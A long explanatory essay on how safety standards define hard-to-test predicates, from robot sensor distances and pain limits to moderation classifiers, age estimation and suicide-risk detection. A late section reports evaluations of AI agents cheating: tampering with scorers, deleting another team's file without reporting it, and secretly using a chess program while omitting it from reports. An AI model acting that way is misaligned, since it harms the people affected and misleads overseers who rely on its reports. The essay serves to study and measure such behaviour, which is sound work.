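
- anyone who enters the zone puts some part of their body in it that is at least as easy to detect as the test piece;
- the device detects anything that is at least as easy to detect as the test piece.

A laboratory can test the claim about the device with a cylinder, using the same one for every vendor's device. The claim about people depends on measurements of human bodies and how people move, so it can be wrong even when every device passes.

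The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed a detection zone to begin as high as 300 mm above the floor. The insurers' research institute asked 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over, the youngest people the standard covers, to crawl under an invisible zone. At 300 mm, 41 got through undetected, compared with 30 out of 41 at 250 mm and only one at 200 mm. The current edition sets the limit at 200 mm where the device serves only to detect whole-body access, and allows 300 mm only if a risk assessment shows that this is enough. The remedy was to lower the zone, which didn't require changing the definition of a person or retraining a sensor.

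### Turning detection into distance

A sensor that detects someone too late is useless, so ISO 13855 also specifies how far it must be from the danger. The basic formula in the current edition is

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the *separation distance* between the detection zone and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time the whole system needs to make the machine safe. D_DS is how far someone can reach past the device before it reacts. Z covers further allowances, such as measurement error. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives K as 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a moving arm, and permits the walking speed when S exceeds 500 mm.

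DGUV works through an example of a robot guarded by a three-dimensional sensor mounted above it. The system takes 0.3 seconds to stop the robot, during which a walking person covers 1,600 mm/s × 0.3 s = 480 mm. The sensor may misjudge the person's position by 50 mm. The other terms depend on the smallest object that the sensor reliably detects.

If that object is 55 mm across, the sensor will typically detect an arm from the elbow upwards, so only a forearm and hand can get past it. The standard's formula for this range gives a reach of 12 × (55 − 40) + 208 = 388 mm. The size of the object itself is added too, because it may have to be fully inside the zone before the sensor reacts:

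S = 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 mm

A sensor that detects only objects of 70 mm or more may miss a whole outstretched arm, so the allowance for reach rises to 850 mm. The last column below gives the floor area inside the zone, assuming the robot can reach 1 metre in every direction.

| Smallest object detected | Allowance for reach | Separation distance | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm | 12.2 m² |
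| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm | 18.9 m² |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm | 20.9 m² |

Vendors therefore do not need equally good sensors. A vendor can still sell a coarse sensor, but the customer has to give up more floor space. A similar rule for cars would let vendors keep different pedestrian detectors and require cars with weaker detectors to drive more slowly.

The ISO calculation excludes people who run, jump or fall, and children under 14. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 900 mm in the same 0.3 seconds, which is 420 mm more than the formula allows. These exclusions are reasonable in factories, which can control who comes in and discourage running. On a street, however, children and people who run or fall are among those a car most needs to detect.

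ISO 13855 is also a general standard, and a standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over it. Committees can therefore share one method and still set a different distance when a machine's purpose requires it.

### How hard a robot may press

Some robots work beside people with no barrier and may touch them. For these robots, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification ISO published in 2016, translates "do not hurt the worker" into limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, absorbs most of that document and puts the limits in an annex marked "informative", so they are guidance, not requirements. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a complete application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper, for example, may be dangerous with a blade.

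To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers model a collision as two masses with a spring between them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation. Let m_R be the mass of the robot that takes part in the impact, m_H that of the body part, k the stiffness of the tissue, and v the robot's speed. When the tissue is most compressed, it has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where

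μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring compressed with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg strikes a forearm. The specification gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, a stiffness of 40 N/mm and a force limit of 160 N for sustained contact. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification allows at least twice that force for contacts shorter than half a second, so F_max is 320 N. Then μ is 1.67 kg and the robot may move at about 1.24 m/s. If the forearm is pinned against a table, it cannot recoil, so μ becomes the robot's full 10 kg and the same force limit permits only 0.51 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's speed calculation does not explicitly cover the pinned case, although it is more dangerous.

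Integrators, the companies that install robots, can check the result by measurement. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) describes a device that uses a spring, in some cases with a pad, to represent a part of the body. The spring's stiffness is 75 N/mm for a hand, 25 for a chest and 150 for a forehead. The robot strikes the device, which records force and pressure, and the installation fails if either is over the limit. As with the cylinder, different companies can test against the same object, but this one represents how a body yields rather than how it looks.

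### Where the limits came from

The insurers' first recommendations, from 2009, relied on searches of the injury literature. DGUV derived the recommended values by analogy with existing limits for mechanical strain on the body. It then paid for a study at the University of Mainz, described in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. Researchers pressed a probe with steadily increasing force against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The volunteers pressed a button when the pressure began to hurt, as DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains.

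| Place | Measure | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | Force | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Chewing muscle | Peak pressure | 34 N/cm² | 66 N/cm² | 182 N/cm² |
| Index fingertip | Force | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |
| Index fingertip | Peak pressure | 84 N/cm² | 185 N/cm² | 341 N/cm² |

Pain thresholds vary so much between people that setting a load limit means choosing a point in the distribution. *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the limit is based on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. At that load, about three-quarters of the volunteers would already have felt pain, so "does not hurt" means something closer to "hurts most people slightly and injures almost nobody". The choice has some support, since the Mainz researchers found only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. But it is a value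 judgement, and a worker told only that a robot respected the pain limits would probably not guess that one had been made.

Researchers have criticised the limits as both too strict and too lenient. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reported the view that pain onset was an unsuitable threshold because it restricted force and pressure. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that volunteers began to feel pain below the specification's limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them.

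The shape of the robot also matters. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men, raising the speed in steps of 0.1 m/s until it hurt. A wedge typically caused pain at a lower force than a rounded cylinder. Han and colleagues doubt that one force limit for each body region can ensure safety for robots of many shapes. The separate pressure limit is meant to account for differences in shape, but they could not measure pressure reliably in such short impacts.

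The limits are based on the pain thresholds of the 100 Mainz volunteers, who were healthy. Forty were metal workers, who had higher thresholds than the rest, and men had higher thresholds than women. DGUV warns that the results do not readily transfer to sick people. The sample suits ISO 10218 fairly well, because the standard covers only workplaces where the people are working adults. A maker of care robots who used these limits would be applying them to much frailer people.

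Better data have been slow to reach the standard. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues call most of the 2016 limits preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. A 2019 report for DGUV announced that the Fraunhofer Institute in Magdeburg had collected enough measurements to set verified limits for every body location and type of contact. Yet the 2025 edition kept the old limits, according to Zanella and colleagues. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says the standards committees will take the new results into account in the next revision.

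Even so, this dispute is easier to examine than the one over pedestrians, because critics can see the number, repeat the experiment and propose a different one. Nobody outside a car company can do that for the boundary its network has learned.

### Why a cylinder cannot certify a neural network

Machine-safety tests work because the sensor's physics is simple. A scanner that detects a thin, dark cylinder at 4 metres will almost certainly detect a thicker, brighter object in the same place, so one hard case covers many easier ones. Learned perception does not guarantee this. In the night-time braking tests described earlier, two of the three cars did not slow at all for a mannequin wearing reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to see.

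Without that assurance, a tester has to sample. If a network detects people in 3,000 independent trials without a miss, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000. This holds only for people and scenes like those in the trials.

Protective devices that use stereo vision, which locate objects by comparing two camera images, can still be tested with a test piece because they only have to detect that something of a certain size is there. ISO 13855 covers these devices but does not specify exactly how to position their zones, so DGUV had to adapt the rules for its three-dimensional example.

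Standards bodies have so far mostly standardised the development process for networks that recognise classes of object. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage their datasets with those requirements in mind, and make a reasoned case that the result is safe enough. Vendors A and B could both follow it carefully and still put the man with the bicycle in different classes, because each writes its own requirements and collects its own data.

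ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report on functional safety and AI that sorts AI technology into three classes. The first can be developed using existing safety standards, the second could be if additional methods were used, and the third has no known set of methods that would be sufficient. ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Khlaaf explains that the third class exists because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an inspector can approve every line of the training code without approving the definition of a pedestrian that the model learns.

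A practical compromise is to have a conventional device control stopping. A learned system could steer a warehouse robot around people, predict where they are going and give them more room than boxes. A certified scanner would stop the robot whenever anything came within the separation distance. Two vendors' learned systems could then differ on what they classify as a person without endangering anyone inside that distance. This works for a slow robot that can stop for a box without much trouble. A car at 100 km/h cannot brake hard for every plastic bag, so it has to rely much more on its classifier.

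### States with no test piece

For a care robot, a rule such as "stop if the person is distressed" cannot be tested by placing a physical object in front of a camera. Actors' faces would be a poor substitute, because some people show little when distressed and others cry when happy.

The pain study is a limited model for measuring distress, because distress has no dose comparable to force. Pain is also private, but the Mainz team could increase a known force newton by newton and ask people to press a button when pain began. Researchers could likewise show volunteers a robot's behaviour and record when they report distress, but their distress would depend on what they remember, expect and understand, so the same movement might frighten one patient and amuse another.

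The contact limits also restrict only the robot's own force, which it can measure. The robot doesn't need to recognise pain because the limits rely on the earlier experiment to account for what the worker feels. A maker of care robots could similarly limit speed, loudness and how close the robot comes, and add a button that always makes it stop. Competing vendors could share such limits and test them easily. These measures would protect people who can press the button or who are upset by the robot's speed, loudness or closeness. A patient with dementia who is frightened by the robot's voice and cannot find the button would still depend on a classifier that no standard test piece can check.

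## Language models: categories of harm and the users they concern

Chatbots depend heavily on predicates, such as "distressed", that have no standard test piece. A chatbot may have to decide whether a sentence is hateful, or whether the user is under 18 or thinking about suicide.

### Twelve categories of harmful text

The best-known shared list of harms for chatbots comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a project to benchmark the speed of AI hardware. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the safety benchmark that uses the list. It has 12 hazard categories in three groups:

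| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical hazards | Non-violent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual hazards | Sexual content; specialised advice (electoral, financial, health or legal) |

Contextual hazards depend on the situation. For example, a sexual story may be acceptable on a site for adult fiction but not in a homework helper.

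*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a benchmark that an open working group designed by consensus. Its authors include academics and employees of NVIDIA, Meta, Google and Intel, but none lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral as an employer. For the first version, the group spent ten weeks reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewing 12 experts from civil society. The paper says the group wrote a new taxonomy because the existing ones had gaps, then compared it with 17 others and found similar categories. Agreement on the names of harms therefore seems fairly easy to reach.

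The definitions behind the names differ more. Hate is a useful example because two vendors, OpenAI and Mistral, offer moderation services that detect it and publish what they mean by it. In summary:

| Publisher | What counts as hate |
|---|---|
| MLCommons | A chatbot's response that demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics |
| OpenAI | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on a listed characteristic, such as race, religion, disability or caste |
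| Mistral | Prejudice, hostility or calls for discrimination based on protected characteristics, including slurs and persistent bullying on those grounds |

OpenAI adds that hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment, a separate category. Mistral's definition of hate explicitly includes slurs, so a friendly sentence that contains a slur seems to count as hate. Under OpenAI's definition, that depends on whether the sentence as a whole expresses hatred.

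Some companies have adopted the MLCommons list, sometimes with changes. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a model that checks chatbots' inputs and outputs, uses 13 hazards based on an earlier version of the list and adds a fourteenth for abuse of code-running tools. *Hazard reference*, from the software company Akka, names MLCommons' AILuminate as its primary taxonomy but puts defamation, which MLCommons lists separately, under non-violent crimes. Other companies have their own lists. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, Mistral's had nine at launch, and NVIDIA's safety model has 23, although the lead author of the AILuminate paper is an NVIDIA employee.

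A vendor can also take the AILuminate test without adopting its categories. The test has 12,000 private prompts in each language, and a group of specially trained language models judges whether each response breaks the rules. People check a small share of these judgements. MLCommons then grades the chatbot against a reference system. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its responses, the grades are:

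| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Below 1% |
| Good | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Above 3% |
| Poor | Above 6% |

Suppose MLCommons later chose a safer reference system that breaks the rules in only 1% of its responses. A chatbot that breaks them in 2% would fall from Good to Fair without changing.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned Good or Very Good in ordinary use, and every model did worse on prompts designed to trick it. The grades compare vendors by one definition, as the UN's driving tests do, but classifiers still judge the responses. If the classifiers and a chatbot fail to recognise the same harm, the chatbot will pass. For suicide and self-harm, MLCommons brought in a psychiatry group from Stanford to judge responses, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. This is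 the kind of deference to specialists that Putnam described.

### Seven systems read the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), the largest published comparison of hate-speech classifiers, shows how far vendors differ without a common definition. The study used over 1.3 million sentences built from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added one of 55 hateful phrases. Most also ended with an incitement, ranging from a mild suggestion of hostility to a specific call to action. Because every group appeared with the same phrases, a difference in scores between groups could come only from the group's name. Further sets of sentences were positive or neutral.

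The researchers ran the sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

These averages are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look, because each vendor has its own scale. Two systems could classify every sentence the same way even if one averaged 0.9 and the other 0.6. Also, Perspective is designed to score toxicity, which includes rudeness, so it measured something slightly different.

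The verdicts also depend on thresholds. From the pattern of results, Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's moderation service flags text that scores above 0.629, and OpenAI's flags text that scores above about 0.40. The general-purpose models had no single threshold. Mistral Large, for example, began to label sentences about Christians as hate speech at a score of around 0.4, but sentences with slurs against Black people only above 0.6.

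The positive sentences give clearer evidence, because there the scores fall on opposite sides of the two services' thresholds:

| Sentences | Mistral's moderation service | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, about members of the Ku Klux Klan | Above 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Positive, about white nationalists | Above 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.943 | 0.417 |
| Hateful, about Christians | 0.970 | 0.814 |

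Praise for the Klan is hateful if the test is whether a text supports a hateful group, but harmless if the test is whether it attacks anyone. Each service seems to apply its own test consistently, which suggests that their definitions differ. The services also scored slurs in positive sentences differently. For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. The low scores fit OpenAI's published wording, under which the test is whether a text expresses hate.

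The systems agreed most about groups that discrimination law usually protects. Scores varied least for hateful sentences about sexual orientation, with a standard deviation of 0.194, and most for groups defined by education or interests, at 0.311 each. The figure for class was nearly as high, at 0.296. One would expect this pattern if vendors agree that race and sexuality are protected characteristics but have not settled whether being a university graduate or an animal-rights activist is one. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2.

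Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to measure the models' own. Their sentences were artificial and in English, and the vendors have since replaced most of the models. Newer models may agree more about hate speech, but the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by He and colleagues, described earlier, found that later models still disagreed about many replies even when they all applied the same written rules.

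### Mistakes that the services share

Agreement between moderation services can be misleading. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. They used existing datasets of labelled text, so they could count errors as well as disagreements.

All five services missed too much implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and often doesn't name a group. One example from a dataset claims that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. This would be hateful under the definitions of MLCommons, OpenAI and Mistral, so a service that allows it has failed to apply its definition. The services also flagged too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech), reclaimed slurs, and ordinary content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+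 people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services performed slightly better than the others.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. That would explain why they wrongly flag counter-speech, which often names the group it defends, and miss implicit hate speech, which often names no group. Because the services share this weakness (a common-mode failure), a second service may not correct the first one's mistakes. A website that removed only posts flagged by both could still remove a harmless post about a mosque.

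When a vendor flags a reclaimed slur as harmful, the reason is harder to identify. The vendor might mean to allow reclaimed slurs but fail to recognise them, or it might have decided that a slur is unacceptable whoever uses it. An outsider who sees only the verdict cannot tell which explanation is correct.

### Changing the definition and keeping the text

One way to find out is to change the definition, keep the texts the same and see which disagreements remain. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues did this with people, asking three groups of 20 annotators whether 200 social media posts were hateful. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that used its own judgement, 0.15 in the group given a short definition and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. The short definition, which was about as long as those in the table above, did not improve agreement. If classifiers respond in the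 same way, vendors who adopted only the MLCommons definition of hate would gain little agreement until they also agreed on guidelines and examples.

The same experiment is difficult with a conventional classifier, because it learns its definition from labelled examples and must be retrained to apply a new one. Suppose a vendor trains a classifier on a policy that bans all slurs and tests it on one that allows reclaimed slurs. If nearly all its new errors are reclaimed slurs, the change of policy caused them. If it also misses the remark about melanin, which both policies ban, that error comes from the classifier.

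*Policy-adaptive classifiers* make the test easier because they take the policy as input along with the text. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, with weights that anyone can download. A researcher could give two vendors' classifiers the same policy. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 posts under their own policies, but on only 80 when both use vendor A's. Most of the disagreement then came from the policies. The researcher can ask the people who wrote A's policy how it applies to the remaining 80 posts. If they have a clear answer, one classifier is wrong, and if they do not, the policy needs another clause or example.

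Such classifiers do not yet follow a new policy reliably. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-safeguard labelled fewer than half of the texts correctly under all the policies it was given. This measure is strict because a text counts only if every label is right. A classifier that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 44%. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of examples for a single policy can do better. A vendor may therefore have to choose between a classifier that can adopt a shared definition quickly and one that applies the vendor's own definition more accurately.

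### "Under 18": a fact that vendors estimate

Unlike hatefulness, a user's age is not a matter of interpretation, but vendors usually have to estimate it.

ISO/IEC 27566-1, published in December 2025, gives vendors a common vocabulary for dealing with this. *Age assurance* is its general term for ways of establishing whether someone is old enough for something. They fall into three main types:

- *Age verification* works from a date of birth, for example on a passport.
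- *Age estimation* works from features that change with age, such as a face or a way of behaving.
- *Age inference* works from facts that imply an age, such as having a mortgage.

The standard also describes the characteristics an age assurance system should have, including privacy and security. It leaves the age limit and the acceptable error rate to lawmakers and the services that use such systems, so two vendors could both conform to the standard and still let very different numbers of children through.

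Age estimation needs a safety margin because its errors are often several years. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST tested six programs that estimate age from faces. On one large set of visa photographs, the best had an average error of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 for the best program a decade earlier. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, an average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years. A service with a legal limit of 18 can reduce the number of children it admits by demanding further proof from anyone who appears to be under a higher *challenge age*:

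| Challenge age | 17-year-olds let through | 20-year-olds asked for proof | 30-year-olds asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 15% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 90% | 10% |

British shops that sell alcohol use a similar rule, under which the cashier asks for identification from anyone who looks under 25.

The margin can depend on the quality of the estimator. If a regulator allowed no more than 1% of 17-year-olds through, the challenge age would have to be

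T = 17 + 2.33σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds 1% of the time. With σ at 3.9 years, T is about 26. A vendor with half the error could use 21.5 and would bother far fewer adults. This resembles the rule for industrial sensors, where a coarser sensor is acceptable if the customer gives up more floor space. The calculation assumes that errors are the same for everyone, which is optimistic. NIST found that they were nearly always larger for women's faces, so a margin that works on average might admit more girls than boys.

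Chatbot vendors have started to estimate age from behaviour as well. In January 2026, OpenAI began to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as an account's age and the times of day it is active. It gives those users a more restricted version, and misclassified adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use Claude. It said in December 2025 that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors, and that it was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of age in conversations.

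Wrongly closing an adult's account does more harm than wrongly restricting it, so a vendor that closes accounts has reason to set a higher threshold for treating a user as a child, just as a carmaker does if it worries more about needless braking. One vendor could then treat a user as a child while another treats the same user as an adult, even if both vendors' classifiers gave the same probability. A regulator could compare the classifiers themselves by asking vendors for the probabilities and checking them for users whose ages it knows.

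### "At risk of suicide": a judgement with no birth certificate

The MLCommons category of suicide and self-harm concerns what a chatbot writes. Whether the user is at risk is a separate predicate, and a chatbot can get one right and the other wrong. For example, it might never encourage self-harm but still miss the possible risk when someone who lost their job that day asks about tall bridges, and answer cheerfully.

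No record can confirm whether a user is at risk of suicide. Most people who are at risk never attempt it, and someone who gets help in time may leave no sign that the warning was right. Joseph Franklin and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis of 365 studies found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Columbia's experts could agree on how to classify past suicidal events, but judging risk is harder. Researchers therefore compare chatbots with clinicians, although clinicians can be wrong too.

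In 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude followed the clinicians' ratings at the extremes. They always directly answered very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, and never directly answered very-high-risk ones. For the levels in between, how often the chatbots answered directly had little to do with the level of risk. Gemini gave direct answers far less often than the other two, even to some harmless questions.

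The study recorded whether each chatbot answered directly, which depends both on the chatbot's estimate of the risk and on how its maker weighs an unhelpful refusal against a dangerous answer. The results therefore don't show that Gemini's estimate of the risk was higher. To separate the two factors, the researchers would also have had to ask each chatbot to estimate the risk.

Inbar Levkovich and Zohar Elyoseph (2023) asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate the risk of a suicide attempt in written case descriptions, and compared the ratings with those of 379 mental health professionals. GPT-3.5 often rated the risk lower than the professionals did, and GPT-4 rated it about the same. Because two versions of one vendor's product rated the same cases differently, an agreement between vendors would have to specify the version and require a new test for each release.

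Disagreement among clinicians limits how precise any such test can be. In 2025, clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier that matched a given clinician in 75% of cases might therefore be doing as well as another clinician would.

Rarity also makes vendors hard to compare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose vendor A's classifier detects 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, while vendor B's detects 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

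| | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| B | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |

A would report over 11,000 users at risk and B about 2,000, even though their user populations and definitions are identical. A's settings make sense if a flag leads only to a gentler reply and a helpline number. If a flag leads the company to call the police, its nearly 10,000 false alarms per million users would be hard to defend.

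### One outside tester defines "cheating"

An outside tester can compare vendors that haven't agreed on a definition by applying its own definition to all of them. The security company Gray Swan did this in December 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the definition covers three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

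| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Other organisations draw the boundary elsewhere:

- The UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, counts an action if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and the agent uses it as a shortcut to the goal.
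- NIST counts solving a task in a way that exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how its designers built it.
- OpenAI counts exploiting a shortcut in the task or scorer to get credit without showing the behaviour under test.

An agent that rewrites the scoring program to report success is cheating by all four definitions. Deleting the file is cheating by Gray Swan's definition, and by AISI's if the other team's files were out of scope. It is probably not cheating by NIST's or OpenAI's if the test measured only how much space the agent freed, because the agent did free it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of users' complaints about AI agents, also separates such cases. It labels 6.0% of its 3,607 reports as reward hacking, a common name for this kind of cheating, but 17.2% as destructive actions and 43.4%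 as overeagerness. Comparing that 6.0% with Gray Swan's rates would mean comparing different predicates.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of the British AISI's cybersecurity test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures also cannot show whether agents have improved since, because they cover different models and tasks and use a different definition.

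Within Gray Swan's table, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too wide for the definition of cheating to explain. Even if a narrower definition excluded half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating, its rate would still be above 31%. The order of the models in the middle is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a different mix of scenarios could move models that tend to cross boundaries past models that tend to tamper with scorers. A model's vendor also doesn't predict its rate well, since Google's two models are further apart than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

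Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. It keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data. That makes the scores harder to inflate, but it also means vendors and critics can't examine a borderline scenario and argue that the agent did nothing wrong.

Some agents may cheat because they understand the rule differently. AISI found that models which admitted to an action it counted as cheating often described the action as allowed, possibly from a genuine misunderstanding. Hoang (2026) tested this in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* by telling OpenAI's Astra model that an evaluation would measure "your ability" to play chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang then defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own knowledge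 and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts.

On this evidence, much of the behaviour came from an ambiguous phrase, though there were only five attempts. A model that still used the program 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of not using it in any of the five. The definition also amounted to an instruction, so it may have worked as a prohibition. A misreading does not explain why the model had never mentioned the chess program in its final reports. A tester could run every scenario with and without an explicit definition and publish both rates, which would show how much of each vendor's cheating a clearer rule would prevent.

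## The case against a single definition

Gray Swan could compare 20 models because it applied one definition of cheating to all of them. Building every vendor's product on one definition would be a bigger step. The products might then fail together, and the definition would be hard to change once they depended on it. Vendors could also tune their products to the agreed examples, and countries that define a word differently would have to accept someone else's definition.

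### When a second system helps

As in the earlier example of cars that exchange reports, two classifiers that each miss 5% of people will both miss the same person 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if the errors have a common cause. For two systems that each miss a share m, with a correlation ρ between their errors, the general formula is

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

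The argument from common-mode failure assumes that a shared definition raises ρ and that there is a second system to catch what the first one misses. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, describe an industrial plant where the second assumption holds, because two safety channels monitor the plant and either can shut it down. The assumption also holds for a car whose driving software and emergency braking can each stop it, and for a website that sends every post to two moderation services. Adding a second channel also increases false alarms. If each channel triggers a needless stop 1% of the time, the pair may do so almost 2% of the time.

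Cars from competing vendors mostly don't back each other up like this. If A's car fails to detect the man with the bicycle, B's car is usually not there to brake for him. Suppose half the cars in a town are A's and half are B's, and each vendor's classifier consistently misses a fixed 5% of people. If both classifiers miss the same people, every car misses that 5%. If their errors are independent, every car misses 0.25% of people, and another 9.5% are missed by only one vendor's cars. Pedestrians go undetected in 5% of encounters on average in both cases, so independent errors spread the risk over more people without reducing the total.

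Building systems separately doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this in the 1980s with 27 programmers, who each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification. The programs failed together more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus's *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two of the 48 programs fail, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was a geometrical mistake that many agents made, but ambiguous wording about angles in the specification caused some failures. Diversity still helped, since a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

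How independent the systems remain depends on what they share. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on satellite data that used the same table of status codes. The checks could never disagree about what a code meant, so neither could expose an error in the table. Programmers working from a common specification can at least interpret it differently. By the same reasoning, vendors that share a written definition of "pedestrian" keep some independence, while vendors that share a trained network lose nearly all of it.

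### Errors that vendors already share

The objection is weaker if vendors' systems make the same mistakes even without a shared definition, and language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

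*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two replies was better, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two pedestrian detectors that each miss 5% of people had this correlation, both would miss the same person 2.9% of the time, nearly 12 times the rate for independent errors.

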